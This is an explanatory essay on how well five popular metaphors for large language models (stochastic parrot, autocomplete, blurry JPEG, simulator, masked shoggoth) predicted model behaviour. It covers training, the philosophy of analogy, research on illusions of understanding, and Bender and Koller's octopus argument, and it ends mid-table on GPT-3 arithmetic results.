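# How well popular metaphors for large language models predicted what the models did

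## How language models are made, and where the five metaphors came from

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Developers choose a training task and a body of text rather than writing the model's behaviour line by line. The training process then sets billions of numerical values inside the network, called parameters. It is hard to tell what each parameter does, so since about 2020 researchers and journalists have explained LLMs through comparisons, calling them stochastic parrots, fancy autocomplete, a blurry JPEG of the web, simulators of characters, and a shoggoth (a monster from horror fiction) wearing a mask.

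Each metaphor suggests what a language model will and will not do, and models have since done much that can be checked against those expectations. A fair comparison requires knowing how the models are made and which models each author had in mind.

### Predicting the next token

LLMs process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a researcher who writes under the name janus, illustrates the training task with the sentence "The answer is a question". Given "The", the model has to predict "answer"; given "The answer", it has to predict "is"; and so on to the end of the sentence. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the next token.

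In each exercise the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The answer is" it might give 0.30 to "yes", 0.25 to "no", 0.15 to "a", and spread the remaining 0.30 over everything else (these figures are invented for illustration). The text in fact goes on with "a". The training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Here that is −ln 0.15, or about 1.9; had the model given "a" a probability of 0.30, the penalty would have been about 1.2. The program then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty and goes on to the next exercise. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ the total penalty is

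L = − Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

and training consists of pushing L down over billions or trillions of tokens.

Because the penalty is logarithmic, training favours accurate probabilities over a single confident guess. Suppose "a" follows "The answer is" in 15 per cent of cases, and nothing earlier in the passage shows which cases those are. The model then gets its lowest average penalty by giving "a" a probability of exactly 0.15.

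To generate text, the model computes probabilities in the same way, but there is no correct answer to compare them with. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, so that "yes" comes up thirty times in a hundred and "a" fifteen times. It adds the token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. If the draw produced "a", the text is now "The answer is a", which makes "yes" very unlikely as the next token and "question" or "matter" much more likely. The loop runs until the model produces a stop signal or the text reaches a set length. Because each token is drawn at random and changes the probabilities for the next, the same opening can lead to quite different texts.

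*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of predicting text to a proposal by the mathematician Claude Shannon in 1949. For decades the usual language model was the n-gram model, which predicted each word from the words just before it, usually five or fewer. The transformer, the network design behind most current LLMs, takes in far longer stretches of text and keeps improving as developers add parameters and data. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, which was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text but could do some rudimentary translation and summarising. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and, according to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, 570 gigabytes of training text.

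### From base model to assistant

A model that has had only this training is called a base model. It continues text, and a continuation is often not what the user wanted. In January 2023, Scott Alexander showed an example on the blog Astral Codex Ten of GPT-3 failing to follow a command to write a poem about trees. On the web, a line such as "write a poem about trees" may well belong to a list of school exercises, where the most likely continuation is another exercise.

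Users of base models learned to write the opening text, called the prompt, so that the answer they wanted was also the likely continuation. One method was to list several questions with correct answers and put the new question at the end. *Simulators* quotes a Reddit user who got the correct answer another way, by telling the model to simulate a "supersmart version of itself".

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers commonly begin with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, here conversations in which an assistant responds well. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for outputs that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores derive from people's ratings of the model's answers. Alexander notes that papers often describe the goal as an assistant that is "helpful, harmless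 and honest", and assumes that OpenAI had a similar goal for ChatGPT, which it released at the end of November 2022.

The assistant still produces its text one token at a time by the loop described above, but post-training has changed its probabilities. After the request for a poem, the opening of a poem is now by far the most likely continuation. Post-training also gives the model a default persona, a character with traits and aims. The model writes as this character unless the prompt calls for another.

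Developers can also apply reinforcement learning to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programs that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, often writing out long intermediate steps. A program checks each result, and training makes the token sequences in the successful attempts more probable. No human has to rate the attempts, and the reinforced text need not resemble anything a person has written. The whole procedure depends on sampling the model's own output and judging its consequences, which, as janus stresses, prediction training does not do. Leading laboratories made this method a large part of their training from 2024 on, after all five metaphors were in circulation.

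### Five comparisons and their first targets

Autocomplete is the oldest of the five metaphors and has no single author. The word first described software that suggests how to finish a word or a line, and it remained a literal description of some products built on LLMs. *Fun with GPT-3* (2020), a programmer's blog post of 18 July, describes about a year of using TabNine, a tool based on GPT-2 that completed whole lines of code. Others applied the word to prose. After The New Yorker printed passages by GPT-2 in an October 2019 article on predictive text, the newsletter Humane Ingenuity called them "computational autocomplete". The economist Tyler Cowen used a near synonym in a Bloomberg column that Axios' *Meet the AI that can write* (2020) quoted on 22 July. Cowen (2020) wrote that GPT-3 was "designed to perform autofill", which might sound unglamorous but was surprisingly powerful. Avoid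 Boring People's *Doctor GPT-3*, an explainer for lay readers, used the phrase "an amazing autocomplete function".

These early uses were friendly and meant to tell newcomers what the system did. By 2023 the comparison was also being used to belittle, as in that year's blog post *GPT3 is Just Spicy Autocomplete*. The blogger put the claim to a chatbot, which denied being just "a fancy version of auto-complete".

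The stochastic parrot metaphor comes from a 2021 paper. Its lead authors were Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI. Their co-authors were Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender's slides for a September 2021 talk list the fourth author as Margaret Mitchell. Google had asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names, and the dispute ended with Gebru leaving in December 2020. That is why Bender's web page *Stochastic Parrots* lists press coverage from that month, before the paper was presented at a conference in March 2021.

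Bender told UW News, the University of Washington's news service, that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was the first exhaustive review of the literature on the risks of fast-growing language technology. Most of the paper concerns energy use, undocumented training data, and bias. It uses the parrot to explain why fluent output misleads people. Bender and colleagues argue that readers supply the meaning themselves because they are used to text that somebody wrote to tell them something. They describe a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities ("stochastic" means governed by chance), with no reference to meaning. They apply this description to systems trained to predict strings of text. Their table lists twelve recent examples, none of them an assistant trained using human ratings. These range from DistilBERT,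 with 66 million parameters, to Google's Switch-C, with 1.57 trillion, and include GPT-3.

The simulator metaphor dates from September 2022, when janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published the essay "Simulators" on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The essay discusses any transformer trained on next-token prediction, especially GPT-3, and what such models would become if their predictions kept improving. Writers on AI safety had long sorted imagined systems into agents, which pursue a goal; oracles, which answer questions; and genies, which carry out commands. In janus's view, GPT-3 was none of these, although it could produce text in which a character behaved like any of them.

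The essay therefore distinguishes the simulator, which is the trained network and the rule by which it continues text, from the simulacra, which are the characters and scenes that appear when the rule runs. It compares the simulator to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam, but a failing grade is evidence about the student, not about the laws. Similarly, janus argued that a wrong answer from one character on one prompt is poor evidence about what the network can do on another prompt.

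The masked shoggoth began as a joke on Twitter. On 30 December 2022 a user remarked that humans could not accept the truth about GPT-3 and had modified it to be understandable. Another user, Tetraspace, replied with a drawing of two shoggoths, the shapeless, many-eyed creatures of H. P. Lovecraft's novella *At the Mountains of Madness*. O'Toole (2024), in *Meme in AI*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reports that the bare creature was labelled "GPT-3" and the one holding up a small smiley-face mask was labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF". The drawing therefore shows a base model and the same model after post-training.

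The shoggoth drawing spread quickly among people who followed AI. Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* lists a version by janus on 14 January 2023, another in February that labelled the layers of training separately, and one that Elon Musk posted on 22 February and deleted after it had received 72,000 likes. Alexander's essay of 26 January connected the drawing to the simulator metaphor, with the mask as the assistant character and the creature as the network, which could write Darth Vader equally well. Kevin Roose introduced the shoggoth to the wider public in The New York Times on 30 May. An AI executive with a shoggoth sticker on his laptop had told him that it was "the most important meme in A.I." (reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?*, 2023). Tetraspace told Roose that the creature stood for something that thinks in a way totally unlike human thought,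 and that it did not have to be evil or sentient.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) introduced the blurry JPEG metaphor in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, published by The New Yorker on 9 February. A JPEG is an image file that saves space by discarding detail, which is called lossy compression. The essay starts with a Xerox photocopier that compressed its scans. In 2013 a German construction company copied a floor plan with three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and in the copy all three were labelled 14.13. The labels were similar enough that the Xerox's compression software stored only one of them. The fault was dangerous because the wrong figures were still legible.

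Chiang asks the reader to imagine compressing the text of the web to one per cent of its size, then questioning the compressed copy through an interface that replies in grammatical prose. The copy would keep the gist but not exact quotations, and the system would fill in missing details with something plausible. Chiang uses the comparison to explain both ChatGPT's skill at paraphrase and its confident fabrications, or "hallucinations". He also uses it to counter the tendency to treat such programs as people.

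### What each comparison describes

The five metaphors describe different aspects of a language model, so they are not rival answers to one question. Autocomplete describes the task on which the base model trained. The parrot describes both that task and the training material, in that the model has only the forms of language to learn from and its output has no speaker's intention behind it. The JPEG describes how much of the training text survives in the parameters, and in what condition. The simulator attributes the model's behaviour to a character that the prompt has called up. The shoggoth describes how the assistant relates to the base model underneath.

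A single reply can fit all five metaphors. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT when a minor composer was born, and the reply is courteous and fluent but wrong by ten years. A program produced the reply one token at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. The sentence follows a pattern common in biographies, and nobody meant to inform anyone by it. The model could not recover the true date from what it retained in training, so it produced a plausible one. The courtesy belongs to an assistant character, and the same network could have written a rude character instead. Developers added the assistant character late in training, to a base model that had no settled manner.

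The metaphors conflict in places. In *Simulators*, janus was looking for a word for role-play with no one behind the mask, whereas Tetraspace drew a mask with something very large behind it. More often, people disagree about what someone adds to a metaphor when using it. Calling a model autocomplete describes its training, and adding "just" also implies a limit on what that training can produce. Cowen accepted the description in his column and, in the next sentence, called the result surprisingly powerful.

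## How a metaphor turns into a forecast

People could not tell from the comparison with autocomplete alone how much to expect of GPT-3. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied how people reason from a familiar thing to an unfamiliar one, and their work helps identify when a comparison starts to imply something that a later result could contradict.

### Known likenesses, known differences and open questions

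In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the British philosopher Mary Hesse divided an analogy into three parts. The positive analogy consists of the properties people know two things share, the negative analogy of those they know the two do not share, and the neutral analogy of those they are not yet sure about. Her main example compares gas molecules to billiard balls. Both move and collide, so motion and impact belong to the positive analogy. Billiard balls have colours and molecules do not, so colour belongs to the negative analogy. The neutral analogy contains the properties of billiard balls that physicists have not yet confirmed or ruled out for molecules.

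A metaphor's forecasts come from its neutral part, the features not yet known to be alike or different. Repeating a known likeness only restates what people have already observed, and a known difference gives no reason to expect a further likeness. In a passage reproduced in CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models*, Hesse writes that one main function of a model is to suggest extensions of a theory. A model can do this because scientists know more about it than about the subject they are trying to explain.

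The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies her terms to the physicist Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, in which an electron circles a nucleus at certain permitted distances. The model's early success showed that it had positive analogies to real hydrogen. Physicists did not yet know whether it would also work for atoms with more than one electron, so that part of the analogy was neutral. When they tried it, the model failed, and that part became negative.

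Results keep moving properties out of the neutral part, so its contents depend on the date. In the summer of 2020, phone autocomplete and GPT-3 were known to be alike in using the preceding text to assign probabilities to what came next. They were known to differ in that the keyboard offered a few words for its owner to choose from, whereas GPT-3 could continue for paragraphs. Nobody yet knew whether GPT-3's successors would share the keyboard's inability to follow an argument or solve an unfamiliar problem, so anyone who said that they would, or that they would not, was making a forecast. A writer who remarked in 2023 that ChatGPT invents references, as one would expect of autocomplete, was describing something users had already found.

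Hesse's division does not identify which open properties are likely to carry over. The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed an answer in 1983 with her theory of structure mapping. She argued that people carry over the relations between things and drop most of the things' own attributes. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system concludes that electrons circle the nucleus, as planets circle the sun, but not that the nucleus is hot and yellow. Gentner added that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, a preference she called systematicity. The sun's attraction keeps the planets in their orbits, so a person who carries over the orbits will also look for an attraction inside the atom.

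Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) report experimental support for this account. When adults interpreted analogies, they tended to include relations and omit attributes, and they judged an analogy more apt and more sound when its two sides shared a systematic structure. But an analogy that seems sound can still mislead. *The Structure of Analogical Models in Science* (Gentner, 1980) contrasts explaining light by water waves, which was a powerful aid to reasoning, with the habit of thinking about chemical processes in terms of life processes such as putrefaction.

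In Chiang's JPEG metaphor, limited space leads to lost detail, which leads to plausible errors. A reader can apply the same reasoning to ChatGPT and then extend it to predict that a larger model should make fewer such errors, because a larger image file loses less detail.

The shoggoth gives readers less to carry over. In a 2023 blog post, *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak called it a "perfect metaphor" because no one knows what shoggoths are, so everyone can take it to mean whatever they already think about AI. It fails Hesse's condition, since most readers know less about the monster than about the chatbot. They can still carry over the relation in the drawing, a small mask on a large body.

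Barak also describes a forecast one could draw from an open property. He had argued earlier that human learning is a better metaphor than statistical learning for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. People learn easy things before hard ones, so if the metaphor holds, networks should benefit greatly from curriculum learning, in which developers arrange the training examples in a helpful order. Barak kept the metaphor but wrote that he had yet to see a convincing demonstration of this benefit, although selecting higher-quality text did seem to help.

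### Whether a metaphor claims anything

Philosophers disagree about whether a metaphor makes any claim beyond its literal one. In *What Metaphors Mean* (1978), Donald Davidson argued that a metaphorical sentence means only what its words literally mean. On that view, "a language model is a parrot" means that a language model is a bird, which is false. He held that metaphors still make people notice things, much as a joke or a picture can. One of his reasons for denying that they have a second meaning was that nobody can finish paraphrasing a good metaphor, though someone ought to be able to if it had a definite second meaning.

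Max Black had taken a different view in his essay *Metaphor* (1955). In his example, "man is a wolf", the word "wolf" calls up the common beliefs that wolves are fierce, hungry and always fighting. The reader then sees human beings through those beliefs, which make some human traits stand out and others recede. The beliefs need not be true, as long as speakers share them. Black thought a plain paraphrase loses part of the insight, and he later argued that some metaphors let people see connections nobody had seen before.

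Richard Boyd's *Metaphor and Theory Change* (1979) argues that some metaphors are part of a scientific theory, because scientists have no adequate literal version of it yet. Boyd called these metaphors theory-constitutive. Scientists use them to refer to things whose nature they are still working out. For example, cognitive psychologists described thought as information processing and the brain as a kind of computer before they could state literally what brains and computers had in common. Boyd contrasted these with metaphors that only help to teach a theory scientists can already state in other words, such as the atom as a miniature solar system.

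If Davidson is right, a critic can score only the literal statements that a person made alongside the metaphor, and the credit or blame goes to that person. On Black's view, the critic can also count what readers at the time would commonly have understood by the word. If most readers in 2021 believed that parrots repeat phrases without understanding them, that belief is part of what "parrot" conveyed. But no clear line separates common beliefs from others, so a critic who knows how the models turned out can choose to count the beliefs that failed as predictions.

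Testing a metaphor by Boyd's view takes longer, because it depends on whether researchers who worked from the metaphor for several years made discoveries that others could confirm. The simulator is the most likely of the five to qualify, since janus offered it to researchers as a vocabulary for their work, whereas Chiang was explaining a product to magazine readers.

The three philosophers could at least agree that a literal prediction counts as evidence if a named person put it in writing and tied it to the metaphor. Evidence about how readers probably understood a word is weaker, because critics usually reconstruct it after the event.

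### The assumption that does the forecasting

The step from metaphor to prediction is easiest to see with autocomplete, because its literal content is so small. Call that content M: the model learned by predicting the next token. M places no limit on what the model can do. To get a limit, or the absence of one, a person has to add an auxiliary assumption, an extra premise without which nothing testable follows. Two such assumptions have been common:

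- A₁: good prediction needs only surface statistics, meaning facts about which words tend to appear near which others.
- A₂: good prediction needs a model of what the text is about.

M and A₁ together imply that once a network has learned the common word patterns, further training should make its prose smoother without giving it new abilities. M and A₂ together imply that its abilities can grow much further, because the network can keep reducing its penalty only by representing more of what people write about.

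Suppose a training text contains "412 − 187 =". A network that uses only surface statistics can predict that a number comes next, probably one with three digits, but it will favour the right number only if this exact problem has already appeared in its training data. A network that has learned to subtract can give nearly all its probability to 225. It will also receive a lower penalty on every other subtraction in the training text, so training favours a network that can subtract, provided the network is large enough and there are enough examples.

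The average penalty does not clearly show which assumption is right. In an invented example, one token in a hundred depends on following the subject matter and the rest depend on common phrasing. If training raises the model's probability for that one token from 0.1 to 0.9, the penalty on it falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, but the average over all hundred tokens falls by only 0.022. A model can therefore gain an important ability with little change in its average penalty.

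Barak gives real figures of this kind from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. The average penalty was 1.97 for a version with 13 billion parameters and 1.73 for the full version with 175 billion. He converts these to a probability of about 14 per cent for the correct next token in the smaller model and 17.7 per cent in the larger. On subtraction with three-digit numbers, the smaller model got 9.2 per cent right and the larger one 94.2 per cent. Both models were autocomplete in the same sense, but only the larger could subtract reliably. Barak was writing three years after those results, so his argument is consistent with them but did not forecast them. It does show that M left open whether a model could subtract.

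Specialists were divided over a question close to the choice between A₁ and A₂. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023) cites a survey of the field on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Fifty-one per cent thought it could and 49 per cent did not. Two researchers could therefore agree on how GPT-3 worked and still make opposite forecasts.

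If M and the auxiliary assumption A₁ together imply that a model will never subtract reliably, and a model then does, at least one of them must be false. For a base model, the failure counts against A₁, because nobody doubts that developers trained the model to predict text. When a forecast from the shoggoth or simulator metaphor fails, the metaphor itself may be wrong, because people disagree about whether anything in a real model corresponds to the creature, or to a simulator distinct from its characters.

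### Feeling that one understands

A metaphor can spread for reasons that have little to do with forecasting, such as giving people the sense that they understand how something works. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), an essay in the philosophy of science, argues that people often have this sense without real understanding, or the reverse, and that scientists may also mistake one for the other.

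The best-known evidence comes from 12 studies that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their basic design. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation, rating their understanding again along the way. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, of film plots, or of procedures such as cooking pasta.

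The reason people overrate their understanding is less certain. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day could easily make that mistake. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon can also lead people to lower their ratings, so a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean that someone has found a specific gap in their knowledge of the item.

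After reading the expert's explanation, participants in some of the Rozenblit and Keil studies raised their ratings again, sometimes above the starting level. Rozenblit and Keil took the rise as a sign that people had understood what they read. Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley doubt this in *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?* (2025), because students in their own experiments regularly overestimated how well they had understood an expert text. If they are right, an expert's confident explanation can make people overestimate their understanding again instead of correcting the error.

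Allison Jaeger and Jennifer Wiley extended the question to analogies in *Reading an Analogy Can Cause the Illusion of Comprehension* (2015). They had participants read whole science texts and judge how well they had understood them. Where a text used an analogy, it mapped the analogy in detail onto the scientific idea. Griffin and colleagues point out that readers became overconfident mostly because the analogies lowered their understanding while their confidence stayed about the same.

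*When Analogies Harm* (Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up study, tested whether readers can tell which topics they have understood best. Students read several texts, predicted their score on a five-question test for each, and then took the tests. The researchers calculated the correlation between each student's predictions and scores. Perfect judgement would give 1.00, and earlier studies without special instructions had typically found about 0.27. Some students read versions with analogies, such as comparing the eye to a camera or blood circulation to a city's plumbing.

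In the first two experiments, with 83 and 98 students, the effect of the analogies depended on how students judged their own understanding. Nearly two-thirds relied on superficial signs, such as whether a text had interested them. When the texts contained analogies, the average correlation between these students' judgments and their test scores was negative, so they tended to do worse on topics they thought they had understood better. This happened in the second experiment even though the analogies there had improved test scores. Students who asked themselves whether they could explain the process showed no such harm. In a third experiment, Wiley and colleagues gave 100 students texts with analogies and told half the students to judge their understanding by whether they could explain the process. That half judged more accurately than the others on the main measure, but not clearly so on two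 alternative measures.

The length of the text seems to matter as well. Griffin and colleagues showed 61 students 37 short statements about geology and asked how likely they were to understand a short text about each. For half the students, each statement included a brief analogy, for instance that magma rises through rock as oil rises above vinegar in salad dressing. Their ratings averaged 3.45 out of 5, against 2.96 for the other students, and no statement had a lower average rating with its analogy than without. The researchers then put the same sentences into texts of about a thousand words and gave them to 54 other students. In these longer texts, the analogies had no overall effect on confidence or test scores. With or without analogies, students overestimated their scores by an average of 1.19 answers out of five.

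Experiments with news and public information have also given mixed results. Reijnierse, Brugman and Droog tested 510 people on the greenhouse effect, carbon footprints and greenwashing for *The differential effects of metaphor on comprehensibility and comprehension of environmental concepts* (2025). Some metaphors made people feel they understood slightly better, but none affected how well they actually understood. For *Like a coin spinning in the air* (2026), 1,167 people in the Netherlands read a news article about a quantum computer. People whose article explained the physics understood it better than those who got no explanation, but felt they understood the article less well. Metaphorical explanations worked no better than plain ones.

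Metaphors therefore may not always inflate confidence. The effect is clearest when a comparison is brief and nothing explains how its parts correspond to the subject. Most people encounter "stochastic parrot" and the shoggoth drawing this way. Someone who reads all of Chiang's essay is more like the students who had the longer texts.

### Predicting what a system will do

People's ability to predict a system's behaviour needs to be tested separately from their confidence. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a test in which 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without and then with the model's own explanation of an earlier answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. The sample was small, and the explanations were not metaphors.

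People can predict an algorithm's behaviour well when they have the right mental model of it. Popowski et al. (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, found that participants whose mental model fully matched an algorithm's objective predicted its behaviour with 97.5 per cent accuracy. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants had a model that matched completely or to a high degree, and nearly all of them were predicting algorithms designed to fit ideas that people could easily grasp. But 8 per cent of participants predicted at least 80 per cent of the behaviour correctly with a model that matched poorly or not at all. Correct predictions are therefore good evidence that a person's mental model is right, but not proof.

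No published experiment appears to have taught people one of the five metaphors and then measured how well they predicted a language model's behaviour. The closest is *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), which used videos that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. It measured what mental capacities people attributed to LLMs and, in a second study, how much people relied on an LLM for factual answers, but not how well they predicted what an LLM would do. The best available evidence on the five metaphors is therefore what people who used them wrote and what models later did.

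### Four questions for each case

In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) recommends that scientists use formal modelling and preregistration to guard against their own false sense of understanding. Formal modelling forces them to spell out their assumptions, and preregistration means publicly recording their hypotheses and methods before they collect data. People who coin metaphors seldom do either, but readers can ask four questions about their published statements for much the same purpose.

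1. Was the claim dated? A forecast has to come before the result. For a language model, that means before the behaviour became known, which can be earlier than the paper that made it famous.
2. Did a named person hold it? Critics often attribute to "the parrot view" a prediction that no particular writer made. A quotation with a name attached also shows which auxiliary assumption the writer added.
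3. Could it have failed? "Models will never solve a mathematics problem that is absent from their training text" could fail. "Models do not really understand" cannot, until someone states what a model that did understand would do differently.
4. Did a rival view expect something else? A result that both sides expected gives no reason to prefer either of them.

The curriculum-learning example does well on most of these criteria. Barak published it in 2023, and the expected benefit could have failed to appear, although "extremely useful" sets no exact threshold. Standard statistical learning theory offered a rival view, since it treats training examples as random draws whose order carries no information. The example falls short on timing because Barak stated the expectation in the same passage where he reported seeing no convincing support for it. It therefore shows what the metaphor implied,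 but it is not a forecast made in advance.

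## The stochastic parrot

Bender and colleagues described a language model as a stochastic parrot, a system that haphazardly combines linguistic forms "it has observed in its vast training data", guided by probabilities but "without any reference to meaning". They also denied that generated text is grounded in an intent to communicate, "any model of the world" or a picture of what the reader is thinking. They said this was because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine cannot do so.

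The stochastic parrot metaphor makes two claims about language models. The conceptual claim is that they lack meaning, and whether that is true depends largely on what "meaning" covers. The mechanical claim is that they recombine forms they have already seen, with no model of the world, which researchers can check by giving them new problems or by looking inside them. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also makes a social claim, that fluent text will mislead people and spread the biases of the training data. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a model with an accurate picture of the world could still mislead its readers.

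### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The conceptual claim comes from an earlier paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), in which Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. They defined meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a window, which is not a piece of language.

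Their argument has four steps:

1. Understanding a language requires knowing which expressions go with which intents, and so with things outside language.
2. The training text of a pure language model contains only the expressions.
3. More expressions, however many, cannot supply the missing half of the pairs.
4. A system that lacks the pairs will sooner or later respond differently from someone who has them, because people constantly have new things to say.

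A thought experiment illustrates the argument. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. An octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict B's replies without seeing the things A and B write about. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. The octopus handles small talk well, since the replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote after similar messages. A may accept this reply, but only because she supplies its meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller wrote that the octopus would fail to help her.

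Critics of the first step distinguish between how words relate to one another and how they relate to things, and count both as parts of meaning. A person blind from birth can know that lavender is a pale purple without being able to pick it out. Text could plausibly teach a model a great deal about how words relate to one another. Bender and Koller agreed that models learn "some reflection of meaning", such as which words are similar, but did not count it as meaning, so the dispute is partly about how to define the word.

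The third step faces a more serious objection. Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, pointed out that statisticians often infer things that never appear in their data, because the data's structure reflects them. Suppose the octopus has worked out from the messages where every colour word falls on scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what those words refer to. It then comes ashore and A shows it what "light", "warm" and "saturated" mean, along with their opposites. It can now pick out lavender, although nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael concluded that the octopus must have learned part of the meaning underwater. Bender accepted in a conference chat that a small "toe hold" in the world, combined with the structure of language, could in principle take a learner a long way.

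Some critics think the octopus may not need that much help. If the relations among words are similar enough to the relations among things, a learner could match the two without being given any pairs, much as someone can match an unlabelled map to a coastline. The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. One experiment matched BERT, a language model trained on text, with a network trained on images. For 68 per cent of the concepts tested, the right word was among the 100 nearest of 79,059 candidates. But the matching procedure started from some known pairs of words and images, so the experiment didn't show that a learner could do without them.

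Bender and Koller's second example is easier to check. They imagined a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then asked to run a program and give its output. They called this test "ridiculous", because code does not show what happens when it runs. Colleagues had told them that GitHub also contains unit tests, short checks that state what a program should return for a given input. They replied that a learner could use these only if its developer had equipped it to recognise them. Michael disagreed, arguing that when the text so far is "assertEquals(f(x),", predicting what comes next means working out f(x), so ordinary prediction training already includes practice at working out what code returns.

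Later results support Michael. In *CRUXEval*, Gu and colleagues (2024) asked models to give the output of 800 short functions in Python, another programming language. Code Llama 34B, trained only to predict code and other text, got 46 per cent right. That is far from reliable, but Bender and Koller had used the task as an example of something impossible for such a model.

### Which test would count

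The bear story, meant to support the fourth step, is a poor test of language. Many fluent English speakers could not fight off a bear or improve a catapult, so a bad answer may only show lack of experience. In 2020 the blogger Gwern Branwen got reasonable-sounding advice about bears from GPT-3. Michael was unimpressed, because Gwern had needed a carefully built prompt and GPT-3 had probably seen similar advice from the US National Park Service. He also stressed that Bender and Koller had offered the stories as illustrations. Their claim was that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". Passing any particular test cannot refute this, since a more sensitive one may exist.

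For the same reason, a result from 2025 does not refute Bender and Koller's claim. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and with a model, then say which was which. Participants judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. But these chats were much more limited than the unrestricted conversation Bender and Koller had in mind, and GPT-4.5 had gone through post-training, so it was not a pure language model.

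Michael recalled a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles that were supposed to require common sense. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of its proposers, what to conclude if a statistical system solved them. She answered that the challenge would then not be "the test we thought it was". Systems later scored over 90 per cent, and researchers found flaws in the puzzles that made them easier than intended. Michael thought her caution was reasonable, but warned that if people always respond this way, no evidence can change their minds.

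Bender and Koller similarly explained in advance why a success in machine translation would not refute their conclusion. Some systems had begun to translate after training on separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems ever became as accurate as those trained on translations, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion but would instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding.

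### "Three plus five equals"

An appendix to the same paper contains the clearest dated forecast in this line of work. In December 2019 Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They wrote the opening of a story in which a survivalist gives advice, and printed the first five continuations. The advice in one was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, it was for a man who had only sticks to take his gun. GPT-2 had learned which words go with bears and sticks, but none of its advice would have helped.

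Bender and Koller then had GPT-2 continue the words "Three plus five equals". Of the five continuations, four gave seven, six, ten and five, and one gave no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". They used "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict strings of text, so the forecast also covered larger successors of GPT-2.

They wrote the sentence before the arithmetic results for GPT-3, a pure language model by their definition, were public. They were still checking references in mid-April 2020, and the conference where they presented their paper opened on 5 July. OpenAI posted its GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020), which included the arithmetic tests, on 28 May.

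Brown and colleagues tested models of several sizes. In one condition the prompt contained only the question, and in another it also contained solved examples. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Problem | 13 billion parameters, with examples | 175 billion, no examples | 175 billion, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about half | 76.9 | 100.0 |
| Two-digit subtraction | about half | 58.0 | 98.9 |
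| Three-digit addition | under 10 | 34.2 | 80.4 |
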